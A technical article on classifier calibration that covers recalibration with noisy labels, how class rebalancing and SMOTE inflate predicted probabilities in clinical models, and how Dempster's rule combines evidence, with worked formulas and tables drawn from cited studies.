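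However, two features of the set-up favour underconfidence. The classifier made only four passes through the data, which left little time for memorisation, and the training program fitted its temperatures on labels from the same noisy file. Khan and Misri can't separate the effect of this fitting from the effect of training. Each result with noisy labels comes from a single run.

The direction of this effect agrees with older work. Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, found that label noise made networks underconfident, while small datasets made them overconfident. Standard calibration methods performed poorly when data quality differed between classes.

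Human labelling mistakes are less regular than simulated ones, but forward correction still improves accuracy a little. *ε-Softmax* (2025) tests it on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 relabelled by people. Correction raised accuracy from 77.7% to 79.8% on the noisiest CIFAR-10N labels and from 55.5% to 57.0% on CIFAR-100N. These figures come from the best point in training, so they leave out any later collapse in accuracy, and they don't measure calibration.

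### Recalibrating on noisy labels

An engineer with noisy training labels often has noisy validation labels too. Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*, found that temperature scaling on such labels can leave a medical image classifier worse calibrated than before. If uniform noise changes a share ε of the labels among k classes, a bin with true accuracy a has an apparent accuracy of

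ã = (1 − ε)a + (1 − a) · ε/(k − 1).

Solving for a gives the true accuracy without having to identify which labels are wrong. With ten classes and 40% noise, an apparent accuracy of 0.5 corresponds to a true accuracy of 0.82. Penso chooses the temperature that best matches confidence to these corrected accuracies, and reports results comparable to those obtained with clean validation labels.

The correction needs a good estimate of ε. If the true noise rate is 40% but the engineer assumes 30%, a classifier that is always right appears to be right 85% of the time. The correction also needs the noise rate to be the same in every bin, but annotators probably make more mistakes on hard cases, which tend to fall in the low-confidence bins.

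In *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, Hanada and Futami (2026) estimate the error rates from the labels that several annotators gave the same cases. They trained classifiers on the original labels of four tabular datasets, then simulated two to four annotators for the recalibration data. The table gives ECE measured against the original labels. Binning replaces each probability with the share of positives in its bin.

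| Dataset | Before | Temperature, noisy labels | Temperature, corrected | Binning, noisy labels | Binning, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACSIncome | 6.6% | 12.2% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 0.8% |
| CreditDefault | 8.4% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| HMDA | 6.4% | 15.3% | 4.4% | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| MEPS | 10.7% | 19.1% | 12.1% | 10.6% | 2.4% |

Recalibrating on noisy labels made the ECE worse in seven of eight comparisons and hardly helped in the eighth. An abstention rule based on these probabilities would inherit the error. Correction usually worked well, but the simulated annotators made exactly the kind of errors that the method assumes.

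The human labels of CIFAR-10N are a harder test. Hanada and Futami reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles and used binning. Without correction, recalibration brought the probabilities closer to the human votes but further from the original labels. Correction reversed both changes.

Annotators can also disagree because a picture is ambiguous, not because any of them made an error. A majority vote then hides the ambiguity and causes overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* simulates three groups of cases, including one in which annotators split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority votes gave T = 0.62, which raised confidence. This lowered the ECE against the votes from 3.25% to 1.11% but raised the ECE against individual annotators' labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

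*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports the same problem with real annotators on CIFAR-10H, which has an average of 51 human labels per image. For one network, fitting the temperature to majority votes gave 2.03, while fitting it to the full set of labels gave 3.18. One randomly chosen label per image worked about as well as the full set, because random labels preserve the frequency of disagreement. Fitting to this disagreement is appropriate only if it reflects ambiguity, because fitting to annotators' mistakes causes underconfidence.

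### Label noise with a rare class

Label noise does more damage when one class is rare. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a 1% minority and 5% label noise left 16% of the minority labels correct. At the same rates, a training set of 10,000 cases has 100 in the minority class, but 590 are labelled as minority, and 95 of those labels are correct. A classifier that memorises these labels and predicts them with a confidence of 1 gives the following results when tested on the same cases with their true classes.

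| Predicted class | Cases | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 9,410 | 9,405 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| Minority | 590 | 95 | 16.1% | 0.839 |

Overall accuracy is 95% and the ECE is 0.05, so both measures again hide the failure on minority predictions.

A classifier that learns label frequencies does better. If a case's true probability of being in the minority class is p, the classifier predicts 0.05 + 0.9p. When the two classes are easy to tell apart, it predicts 0.95 for minority cases and 0.05 for majority cases, and classifies them all correctly. But when a case's features carry no information about its class, it predicts 0.059 instead of 0.01, almost six times the true probability.

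Rebalancing can make this worse because it gives more weight to every minority label, including the wrong ones. *CARE* (2026) warns of this effect. To give the two labels equal total weight in the example, each minority label needs about 16 times the weight of a majority label. The wrong labels then carry 42% of the total training weight, up from 5%. Even with easily separated classes, a classifier that learned the reweighted frequencies perfectly would give each majority case a 0.46 probability of belonging to the minority class.

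Many methods treat cases with a high loss as probably mislabelled and discard them. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) tested such methods on tissue images in which the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. Early in training, some correctly labelled minority cases had a higher loss than mislabelled cases, so the methods discarded them. Methods that also relabelled suspicious cases could use more of the data.

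A rare case and a mislabelled case are hard to tell apart because a network may have to memorise both. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard measure of memorisation, which is how much training on a case raises the probability that the network predicts that case's label. A genuine but unusual minority case can score as highly as a mistake, so suppressing all memorisation may remove the examples that a small group most needs. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports that calibrating the network before looking for mislabelled cases can help, with little further gain beyond 100 clean calibration cases. When the calibration labels were noisy, detection was on average about as good as with no calibration.

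Forward correction needs the label error rate of the minority class, which is hard to estimate from few cases. Penso knew of no method for estimating the matrix of error rates from imbalanced data. A common approach is to find the input that most clearly belongs to each class and estimate the error rates from the network's probabilities for that input, so one poor probability can make the estimate inaccurate.

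In *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification*, De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues (2026) instead select a group of cases that almost all carry the same label and count how many carry a different one. Their guarantee includes a sampling error of √(2 ln(k/δ)/m), where k is the number of classes, m is the number of selected cases and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With two classes and δ = 0.05, this is 0.04 for 5,000 selected majority cases but 0.38 for 50 minority cases. The typical error for 50 cases would be much smaller, around 0.03, but still more than half of the 5% error rate.

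## Simulations, patient records and audits of rebalancing

When one class is rare, engineers often rebalance the training data so that the minority class counts for more. In most simulations and patient records, this makes the predicted probabilities for the minority class much too high and does little to help the classifier rank cases. Lowering the decision threshold instead finds about as many minority cases and leaves the probabilities unchanged.

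In some fields, most studies predict rare outcomes. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine-learning studies, found that the minority class made up less than 20% of the data in about 72% of the studies it checked for imbalance, and less than 5% in about 42%. Just over half of the imbalanced studies made no correction, which was probably better for their predicted probabilities.

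### The main methods

- Random oversampling repeats randomly chosen minority cases until the minority is as large as the engineer wants.
- Random undersampling discards randomly chosen majority cases.
- Class weights multiply the training loss on each minority case by a fixed number.
- SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique) adds artificial minority cases.

SMOTE picks a minority case xᵢ, finds its five nearest minority neighbours and chooses one of them, xⱼ, at random. It then places a new case at a random point on the line between the two:

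x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ), with λ drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

For example, if a patient is aged 60 with a blood pressure of 140, a neighbour is aged 70 with a blood pressure of 160, and λ = 0.3, the synthetic patient is 63 with a blood pressure of 146. The method dates from 2002. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite the original paper, half of them outside computer science.

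### Why the probabilities rise

Let π be the minority share in the population. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a case with features x belongs to the minority are

π/(1 − π) × f₁(x)/f₀(x),

where f₁(x) and f₀(x) measure how common those features are within the minority and the majority. Random oversampling and undersampling change the minority share in the training set to some other value, π′, but on average they leave f₁ and f₀ alone. A classifier that fits the rebalanced data perfectly therefore multiplies the true odds by

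r = [π′/(1 − π′)] ÷ [π/(1 − π)].

Giving each minority case r times the weight of a majority case has the same effect.

Suppose 1% of patients have a disease and an engineer balances the training set to 50%. Then r is 99. A patient with a true risk of 5% has odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying these odds by 99 gives 5.2, a probability of 84%.

| True risk | Probability after balancing |
|---|---|
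| 0.1% | 9% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 5% | 84% |
| 20% | 96% |

In this ideal case, rebalancing keeps the patients in the same order, so it can't change the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen minority case gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen majority case. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

The table also shows why a model trained on balanced data detects more minority cases. After balancing, the usual threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a true risk of 1%, which is the minority share of the original data. Training on the original data and lowering the threshold to 0.01 would give exactly the same predictions.

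### Reversing the shift

If q is the probability after rebalancing, the original probability is

p = q / (q + r(1 − q)).

This amounts to subtracting log r from the logit. With q = 0.84 and r = 99, the corrected probability is 0.05. *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) proposes a plug-in correction for models trained on artificially balanced data and tests it with logistic regression and tree-based models, in simulations and on records from the International Stroke Trial. Calibration was very poor without the correction and generally much better with it, while the AUC was the same.

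The formula depends on conditions that often fail in practice. It requires the minority class's share of the population where the classifier will be used, so a figure from one hospital may be wrong for another. If the labels are noisy, the formula restores the minority class's frequency among the labels rather than its true frequency. In the earlier example with 5% label noise, that gives 5.9% instead of 1%.

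The classifier must also have learned the probabilities of the rebalanced data. A flexible model may instead memorise the repeated minority cases, and new minority cases then get less than the full boost in predicted probability. Undersampling can leave too few cases to learn from.

SMOTE breaks the assumption that f₁ stays the same. If it paired minority cases at random, the variance of each feature would be a third lower among the synthetic cases than among the real ones. SMOTE pairs neighbours instead, which reduces this loss of variance when there are few features. It helps less when there are many, because even the nearest neighbours are then far apart.

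### Simulations with known risks

The studies below report two measures that clinical statisticians use, the calibration intercept and the calibration slope. The intercept is the constant that must be added to every logit to make the average probability correct. It is ideally 0, and a negative value means the probabilities are too high on average. The slope is ideally 1, and a lower value means the probabilities are too extreme.

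Van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) ran the best-known early simulation in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*. They trained logistic regression, with and without a penalty on large weights, in 24 scenarios with 2,000 runs each. The scenarios varied the number of training cases (2,500 or 5,000), the number of predictors (between 3 and 24) and the minority share (30%, 10% or 1%).

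Without rebalancing, the median intercepts lay between −0.05 and 0.03. After balancing they were much lower, as the formula predicts.

| Minority share | Expected intercept, −log r | Median intercepts after balancing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | −2.20 | −2.1 or lower |
| 1% | −4.60 | −4.5 or lower |

No form of rebalancing raised the median AUC. Shifting the logits by a constant, fitted on the original training data, brought the intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03, with one exception. The exception was undersampling 2,500 cases with a 1% minority and 24 predictors, which left about 25 cases of each class. Unpenalized logistic regression could then separate the classes perfectly, so its weights kept growing.

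In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models* (2024, published in *Statistics in Medicine* in 2025), Carriero, Luijken and colleagues used a simulation to test whether more flexible learners behave in the same way. Their 18 scenarios varied the minority share (50%, 20% or 2%), the number of predictors (8 or 16) and the size of the training set (half, exactly or twice the number of cases that a standard calculation recommends).

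They combined six learners with oversampling, undersampling, SMOTE, SMOTE followed by a cleaning step, or no correction. The learners were logistic regression, a support vector machine, random forest, XGBoost (which adds up many small decision trees), and two ensembles that undersample internally, RUSBoost and EasyEnsemble. In every scenario, the uncorrected models were calibrated as well as or better than the corrected ones, which overestimated the risk.

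Recalibration did not always correct the predicted probabilities, even though Carriero and colleagues fitted it on the same validation data they used for scoring, which should have made it look more effective than it was. They adjusted only the intercept, so probabilities that were too extreme stayed too extreme. Platt scaling, which also adjusts the slope, might have done better.

### Patient records

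Van den Goorbergh and colleagues also predicted whether ovarian tumours were malignant, using records of 3,369 premenopausal women. About 20% of the tumours were malignant. The intercept was close to zero without correction and between −1.32 and −1.50 after balancing, while the formula gives −1.44. The AUC was 0.79 or 0.80 throughout.

At a threshold of 0.5, the uncorrected model detected only 31% of the malignant tumours and correctly classified 96% of the benign ones. Balancing the data, or lowering the threshold to 0.192 (the proportion of tumours in the training set that were malignant), raised detection of malignant tumours to between 69% and 75%. With either approach, the model correctly classified about three quarters of the benign ones.

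The methods differ when a doctor uses another threshold. A doctor who accepts nine unnecessary referrals for each necessary one should refer at a risk of 10%, and a stricter doctor might choose 30%. After balancing, a predicted risk of 30% corresponds to a true risk of about 9%, so the stricter doctor would refer far too many women. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this harm with net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for each false alarm from the number of true positives. At thresholds of 0.3 or more, the balanced models did worse than referring nobody.

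In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients. They retrained published models and trained several new ones, using both the original data and data balanced to equal class sizes. Balancing lowered the median AUC slightly, by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE, though the undersampling change was not statistically significant. The Brier score, for which lower is better, rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080.

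Their intercepts also show when the formula works. The table compares some of them with −log r. TabPFN is the pretrained network for tabular data described earlier, and gradient boosting is the family of methods that includes XGBoost.

| Outcome and learner | Minority share | Expected after balancing | No correction | Undersampling | Oversampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, logistic regression | 34.9% | −0.62 | 0.03 | −0.63 | −0.61 | −0.67 |
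| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | 0.05 | −2.12 | −2.08 | −2.05 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −0.20 | −3.42 | −3.27 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.05 | −3.16 | −0.91 | −0.36 |
| Raised ketones, TabPFN | 21.6% | −1.29 | 0.07 | −1.31 | 0.61 | 0.02 |

The formula predicts the effect of undersampling well in all five rows. It also works for logistic regression whatever the rebalancing method, but it can fail badly when a flexible learner trains on repeated or synthetic cases. Such a learner can probably isolate those cases without raising the probabilities of new patients nearby. Applying the formula to the oversampled gradient boosting model would change the intercept from −0.91 to +2.12, making the predicted odds of death about eight times too low. Estimating the correction from held-out patients with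 the natural class ratio is safer.

A calibration intercept near zero doesn't guarantee good calibration. After SMOTE, TabPFN had an intercept near zero but a slope of 0.48, so its probabilities were far too extreme. Its Brier score was also worse, at 0.158 compared with 0.140 without SMOTE.

One result favoured rebalancing. When predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, undersampling raised a random forest's AUC from 0.88 to 0.91, although its Brier score worsened from 0.016 to 0.118. The uncorrected forest was already poorly calibrated, with a slope of 0.11. Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes, and a milder ratio should do less damage. With a 4% minority, using one minority case for every four majority cases gives r = 6, compared with 24 for equal sizes.

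Larger datasets gave similar results, according to Intharah and colleagues. They cite a 2026 preprint by Roesler and colleagues on more than 1.8 million surgical patients, in which resampling again harmed calibration and the model trained on the natural class ratio had the highest net benefit. Another 2026 preprint, by Sirikul and colleagues, reached the same conclusion about resampling using data from a large clinical trial. In 2024, Yang and colleagues developed 1,566 models on four health databases and found that resampling generally did not raise the AUC and led to overestimated risks.

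### Pretrained tabular models

TabPFN isn't retrained for each dataset, so class weights are not an option. McDowell and colleagues tested resampling as well as lowering the threshold. Undersampling raised the lower of the two class accuracies to 0.737, slightly above the 0.729 from lowering the threshold, and reduced the computation needed for prediction because the network had fewer examples to process. But it reduced accuracy on the majority class more, so the average of the two class accuracies was 0.779, compared with 0.793 for lowering the threshold.

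Oversampling lowered accuracy on the worse-predicted class from 0.446 without correction to 0.259. McDowell and colleagues attribute this to the network fitting the repeated examples too closely. Synthetic minority cases from a related generative model caused a smaller drop, to 0.407.

Intharah and colleagues tested a newer version, TabPFN-3.5, on 38 tasks. SMOTE lowered its AUC by a median of 0.017 and raised its Brier score by 0.012. Without SMOTE, it ranked cases better than random forest or gradient boosting, whether or not those models used SMOTE. These tests are recent and cover only default settings, but they give no reason to oversample for such a model.

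### A study in which class weights helped

Li, Wang and Lu (2026), in *Too Sure to Be Safe*, reached a more favourable conclusion about rebalancing. They studied networks that flag rare abnormal sequences in computer system logs. A missed anomaly is especially dangerous if the network is confident that the sequence is normal, because nobody will check it. Class weights lowered the average confidence on errors from 0.996 to 0.718 and improved the ECE and Brier score for the abnormal class. Oversampling and undersampling helped only a little.

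Much of the disagreement with the clinical studies comes from the measures used. In the earlier example, 100 patients with a true risk of 5% would each get a predicted probability of 84% after balancing.

| | Original probability (0.05) | After balancing (0.84) |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted class | Majority | Minority |
| Share of predictions that are right | 95% | 5% |
| Average confidence on errors | 0.95 | 0.84 |
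| Brier score, minority patients only | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| Brier score, all patients | 0.05 | 0.67 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0 | 0.79 |

Confidence on errors and the minority Brier score both improve, even though balancing ruined calibration. High confidence on errors also isn't necessarily a fault. A network that makes 1,000 predictions at a confidence of 0.996 and gets four wrong is perfectly calibrated, and its confidence on errors is 0.996.

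Measures computed only on true anomalies improve whenever the predicted anomaly probability rises, whether or not the evidence justifies the increase. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues made the same objection to an earlier study by Wallace and Dahabreh, which used the minority class's Brier score to argue that undersampling improves its probabilities. Wallace and Dahabreh's argument has been influential. *Set Learning for Accurate and Calibrated Models* (Muttenthaler, Vandermeulen and colleagues, 2023), for example, cites them for the claim that standard calibration underestimates minority probabilities.

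A shift in the odds could also explain the headline figure. Multiplying the odds of an anomaly by about 98 would lower a confidence of 0.996 in "normal" to 0.718, without the network learning anything new about anomalies. But the formula predicts the same effect from resampling to the same ratio, and resampling helped much less. Either the ratios differed or the weights changed the training in some other way, such as by changing the features the network learned.

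The aims and the models differ too. An operator may reasonably want missed anomalies to have lower confidence, even if that makes the other probabilities worse. Many of the log detectors were more than 98% accurate, so most of their cases were probably easy. Multiplying the odds by 99 raises a risk of 1 in 100,000 to only about 1 in 1,000, so overall calibration might hardly worsen. Measuring calibration by predicted class, on logs with the natural share of anomalies, would show whether it did.

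### What research on SMOTE measured

Researchers who develop versions of SMOTE have rarely checked for the calibration problem. Intharah and colleagues examined 71 empirical studies, 69 of which proposed a new method for imbalanced data, and found that none had measured calibration. Of those 69, 68 reported that their own method was the best overall. In about half of the 71 studies, the researchers chose their settings using results on the evaluation data.

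The most common measure was the G-mean, the square root of the product of minority and majority accuracy. For a given average of the two accuracies, it is higher when they are closer together, so moving the threshold can raise it without changing the ranking of cases. Intharah and colleagues compared SMOTE against no resampling in their own benchmark of 636 dataset-learner combinations.

| Measure | Share of combinations in which SMOTE did better |
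|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| AUC | 49.7% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 34.3% |

The Brier score was worse with SMOTE in 470 of the 636 combinations (74%). A moved threshold, together with some damage to the probabilities, would produce this pattern.

The audit also drew a random sample of papers that had used resampling on practical problems. Of the 110 applications whose full text was available, 46 had resampled the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets. Weighting the sample by period gives an estimate of 37% for all such applications, with a 95% interval from 26% to 48%. AI agents coded the papers. A second, independent pass agreed on 96% of these entries, and the human authors checked a sample.

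Resampling before splitting the data into training and test sets leaks information between them. Plain oversampling can put copies of the same patient in both sets, and SMOTE can build a training case from a patient who ends up in the test set. Test scores then partly reflect memorisation. More than 20 studies that predicted premature birth had reported nearly perfect results, which fell sharply when other researchers split the data before resampling.

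In 46 of the 110 applications, the test data had also been resampled. This would hide the calibration problem even from a researcher who looked for it, because in a test set that is half minority cases, about 84% of the cases with a stated probability of 84% really are minority cases. Only two of the 110 applications assessed calibration.

### Finding minority cases without rebalancing

The argument for rebalancing is that a classifier that misses nearly every rare case is useless, however good its probabilities are. In the simulations with a 1% minority, logistic regression at a threshold of 0.5 had a median sensitivity of zero. *Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance* found that resampling significantly raised recall for every algorithm it tested. It argues that models trained on resampled data, though they overestimate the positives, can still be useful when doctors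 only need to tell high risk from low risk.

Rebalancing can also improve a weak learner's ranking. In a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács on 104 datasets, which Intharah and colleagues discuss, SMOTE raised the average AUC of a decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881. The benchmark included no strong tree ensemble and no tuned threshold. With random forest and gradient boosting, Intharah and colleagues found no difference in AUC between SMOTE and no resampling. A threshold tuned on the training data beat SMOTE on the G-mean by a median of about 0.04.

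Moving the threshold is therefore the better default when the probabilities matter. If a missed case has a loss of C₁ and a false alarm has a loss of C₀, the threshold with the lowest expected loss is C₀/(C₀ + C₁). For example, if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 0.1. This rule needs calibrated probabilities but no tuning, which is useful when the validation set has few minority cases. Users who weigh the two errors differently can set different thresholds for the same model.

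There is less evidence on small groups of people. *Machine learning performance for a small dataset* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that random oversampling improved fairness between social groups in predictions of complications after a procedure to open blocked heart arteries. Intharah and colleagues found five medical studies that compared disparities with and without oversampling. Four found no harm and one had mixed results.

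Smaller disparities do not guarantee accurate probabilities for each group. In the ideal case, balancing the classes across the whole dataset multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor r. If the original model gave one group half the odds it should have, balancing would leave that group's odds half as large as they should be relative to everyone else's. Subtracting log r from the log-odds afterwards would restore the original error.

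## Combining evidence with Dempster's rule

Dempster-Shafer theory lets a classifier report a lack of evidence separately from its probabilities. But Dempster's rule for combining sources assumes that they are independent. If several sources rely on the same moderate evidence, the rule counts it several times and can turn it into near-certainty.

The statistician Arthur Dempster published the rule in *Upper and Lower Probabilities Induced by a Multivalued Mapping* (1967). Glenn Shafer built a general theory of evidence around it in a 1976 book, and he recalls naming the rule.

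### Mass, belief and plausibility

The frame is the list of possible classes, exactly one of which is true. A mass function divides a total belief of 1 among sets of these classes. Mass on a set means the evidence supports the set without favouring any member of it.

*Classic Works of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Belief Functions* (Yager and Liu, 2007) gives the example of a burglary with three suspects, Tony, Smith and Dick. A witness saw a big person near the bank, and only Tony and Dick are big. If the testimony is 60% reliable, the set {Tony, Dick} gets a mass of 0.6. The other 0.4, called the ignorance mass, goes to the whole frame {Tony, Smith, Dick}, because unreliable testimony carries no information about the culprit.

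The belief in a set is the total mass on that set and its subsets. Its plausibility is the total mass on all sets that overlap it. Belief is therefore 0 for both Tony and Smith, while plausibility is 1 for Tony and 0.4 for Smith.

Many evidential classifiers use a simpler mass function that assigns mass only to single classes and to the whole frame. The belief in a class is then its own mass, and its plausibility is that mass plus the mass on the whole frame, which represents ignorance.

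### The rule

Suppose one source assigns a mass of 0.6 to class A and 0.4 to ignorance (the set of all classes), and another assigns 0.5 to class B and 0.5 to ignorance. Dempster's rule multiplies each mass from one source by each mass from the other and assigns the product to the classes that the two sets have in common.

| | B (0.5) | Ignorance (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **A (0.6)** | Nothing in common, 0.30 | A, 0.30 |
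| **Ignorance (0.4)** | B, 0.20 | Ignorance, 0.20 |

The 0.30 with nothing in common is the conflict, K. The rule discards it and divides the other products by 1 − K, or 0.70, so that they sum to 1 again. The result is 0.43 on A, 0.29 on B and 0.29 on ignorance. In general,

m(S) = Σ m₁(X) · m₂(Y) / (1 − K),

where the sum covers all pairs of sets X and Y whose overlap is exactly S. The order in which the sources arrive makes no difference.

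### From masses to a decision

The pignistic transform turns masses into ordinary probabilities by dividing each set's mass equally among its members. If the frame also contains a class C, the ignorance mass of 0.29 adds about 0.095 to each of the three classes, giving probabilities of 0.52 for A, 0.38 for B and 0.10 for C.

In *Constructing the Pignistic Probability Function in a Context of Uncertainty* (1989), Smets uses pignistic probabilities only for decisions and keeps the belief function as the record of the evidence. *Belief Induced by the Partial Knowledge of the Probabilities* (1994) argues that any other transform would lead to irrational bets. However, *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) points out that pignistic probabilities depend on how finely the frame is divided. With no evidence, a tumour has a 0.5 probability of being malignant if the classes are "benign" and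 "malignant", but 0.67 if "malignant" is split into two subtypes.

Equal sharing also ignores the class ratio. If 1% of patients belong to the minority class, a patient about whom there is no evidence gets a minority probability of 0.5 instead of 0.01. Pignistic probabilities can therefore be badly calibrated when ignorance is high, even if the masses describe the evidence well.

Interval dominance avoids converting the masses into probabilities. It keeps every class whose plausibility is at least as high as the largest belief in any class. In the example the largest belief is 0.43, for A. The plausibility is 0.57 for B and 0.29 for C, so the classifier outputs the set {A, B}. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, show that for the simpler form of mass function, a class c stays in the set when

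m(c) ≥ (largest class mass) − (ignorance mass).

If every class stays in, the classifier abstains. This happens when a single source assigns 0.3 to A and 0.7 to ignorance, because the right-hand side is −0.4, so even a class with no support stays in.

However, when the ignorance mass is small, interval dominance can select a class even in a close call. For example, with 0.53 on A, 0.45 on B and 0.02 on ignorance, the classifier outputs A. Interval dominance is therefore much better at detecting missing evidence than overlap between classes.

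### Turning a fuzzy rule into a mass function

A fuzzy rule has conditions that a case can partly meet, such as "temperature is high and blood pressure is medium". Shiraishi, Ishibuchi and Nakata (2025) turn each rule into a mass function in *A Class Inference Scheme With Dempster-Shafer Theory for Learning Fuzzy-Classifier Systems*.

1. Multiply the degrees to which the case meets the conditions. If a patient's temperature is "high" to degree 0.8 and blood pressure is "medium" to degree 0.75, the degree of match is 0.6.
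2. Multiply the degree of match by the rule's class weights. These are the shares of each class among the training cases that matched the rule, with closer matches counting for more. Weights of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B give masses of 0.54 and 0.06.
3. Put the remaining 0.4 on ignorance.

The classifier then combines all the matching rules with Dempster's rule and predicts the class with the highest pignistic probability.

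The ignorance mass here measures how poorly the case fits the rule, not how little data supports the rule. Two rules that match a case equally well contribute the same ignorance, even if one comes from a few dozen minority patients and the other from thousands of majority patients. The only safeguard is that the classifier leaves out rules with less than a minimum amount of training experience. Wrong training labels change the class weights but not the ignorance mass.

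The classifier treats a missing value as a full match. If the patient's blood pressure reading were missing, the degree of match would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 and ignorance would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the classifier had less information.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez build their masses in a similar way from a fuzzy decision tree. Their useful addition is that when a feature lies far outside the range seen in training, the degree of match falls towards zero and ignorance rises.

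### Counting one source several times

Yager and Liu also describe a scrap of newspaper that predicts a blizzard for tomorrow. A reader who trusts the newspaper completely, but is only 75% sure that the scrap is from today's edition, puts 0.75 on "blizzard" and 0.25 on ignorance. If the reader finds another scrap of the same newspaper with the same forecast, Dempster's rule raises the belief to 1 − 0.25², or 0.94. But either both scraps are from today or neither is, so the belief should stay at 0.75.

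If a source assigns mass s to one class and is counted n times, the resulting belief in that class is 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. A source with mass 0.6 on class A gives a belief of 0.99 when counted five times. Shafer defined the weight of such evidence as −log(1 − s) so that the weights of independent sources add up. Counting the same source repeatedly adds the same weight each time.

In a two-class problem, counting the same evidence five times instead of once raises the pignistic probability of A from 0.80 to 0.995. If 0.80 was well calibrated, the prediction is still right 80% of the time, so Dempster's rule has made it overconfident by almost 0.2.

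Dempster's rule requires independent sources of evidence, but independence is hard to check. In *The Assumptions Behind Dempster's Rule* (1993), Wilson discusses Shafer's standard justification for the rule, which compares each source to a person who encodes a true message with a randomly chosen code. Sources are independent if their codes are chosen independently. Wilson observes that real evidence often resembles this picture too vaguely for anyone to judge whether the sources are independent. He then derives the rule from two other assumptions, which makes the need for independence explicit but doesn't make independence easier to verify. In their foreword to Yager and Liu's collection, Dempster and Shafer say that people were still asking, as they had in the 1980s, how to recognise independent evidence and what to do with dependent evidence.

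Rules learned from one training set are rarely independent. Shiraishi and colleagues describe their rules as independent sources, but their genetic algorithm creates new rules by altering copies of existing ones. It merges some redundant rules, but others can still overlap.

This can hurt a rare class, which may have fewer rules because it has fewer training cases. Suppose five rules each put 0.3 on the majority class, and one rule puts 0.6 on the minority class. Dempster's rule combines the five majority rules into a belief of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. Adding the minority rule gives 0.66 for the majority class, 0.20 for the minority class and 0.13 for ignorance. If the five rules reflect the same few training cases, they should count once, and the minority class would then get 0.51 and the majority class 0.15.

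### Why ignorance never rises

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez prove that adding an informative source can't raise the ignorance mass. Let u be the ignorance mass so far, and suppose the new source assigns a total mass of φ to single classes and a = 1 − φ to ignorance. Before rescaling, the new ignorance mass is u · a.

The new source's ignorance is compatible with everything that the earlier sources supported, so it contributes a to the total that survives conflict. Its mass on classes contributes at least u · φ, because it is compatible with the earlier ignorance. The surviving total, Z, is therefore at least a + u · φ, and

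new ignorance = u · a / Z ≤ u.

The inequality is strict whenever u and φ are both above zero. The argument is symmetrical, so the combined ignorance can't exceed that of any single source.

Dempster's rule reduces ignorance even when the sources contradict each other. If one source puts 0.9 on A and another puts 0.9 on B, each with 0.1 on ignorance, the result is 0.47 on A, 0.47 on B and only 0.05 on ignorance. A user who looks only at the ignorance mass would conclude that the evidence has improved. Anyone who uses the rule should therefore also report the conflict.

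### Zadeh's objection

Lotfi Zadeh criticised the step that discards conflict and rescales the rest. *Zadeh Example* presents his best-known example, in which one doctor gives a patient a probability of 0.99 for meningitis and 0.01 for a brain tumour, while another gives 0.99 for concussion and 0.01 for a tumour. The doctors agree only on the tumour, where the product of their probabilities is 0.0001, so the conflict is 0.9999. Rescaling turns 0.0001 into 1, so a diagnosis that both doctors thought very unlikely becomes certain. The result would be the same if each doctor had given the tumour a probability of one in a million.

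This result arises because each doctor assigned zero to the other's preferred diagnosis. If both doctors are fully reliable, only the tumour is left. Dubois and Prade (1985), in *Combination and Propagation of Uncertainty with Belief Functions*, showed that replacing a zero with a very small value can change the result greatly. If each doctor moves 0.01 from their own preferred diagnosis to the other's, the combined belief in a tumour falls from 1 to 0.005.

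*DSmT* objects that a similar defence, by Rolf Haenni, changes the example instead of solving it. The change seems reasonable for human experts, because a doctor can rarely justify an exact zero. But a fuzzy rule gives zero weight to any class absent from the training cases it matched, and rare classes are the most likely to be absent.

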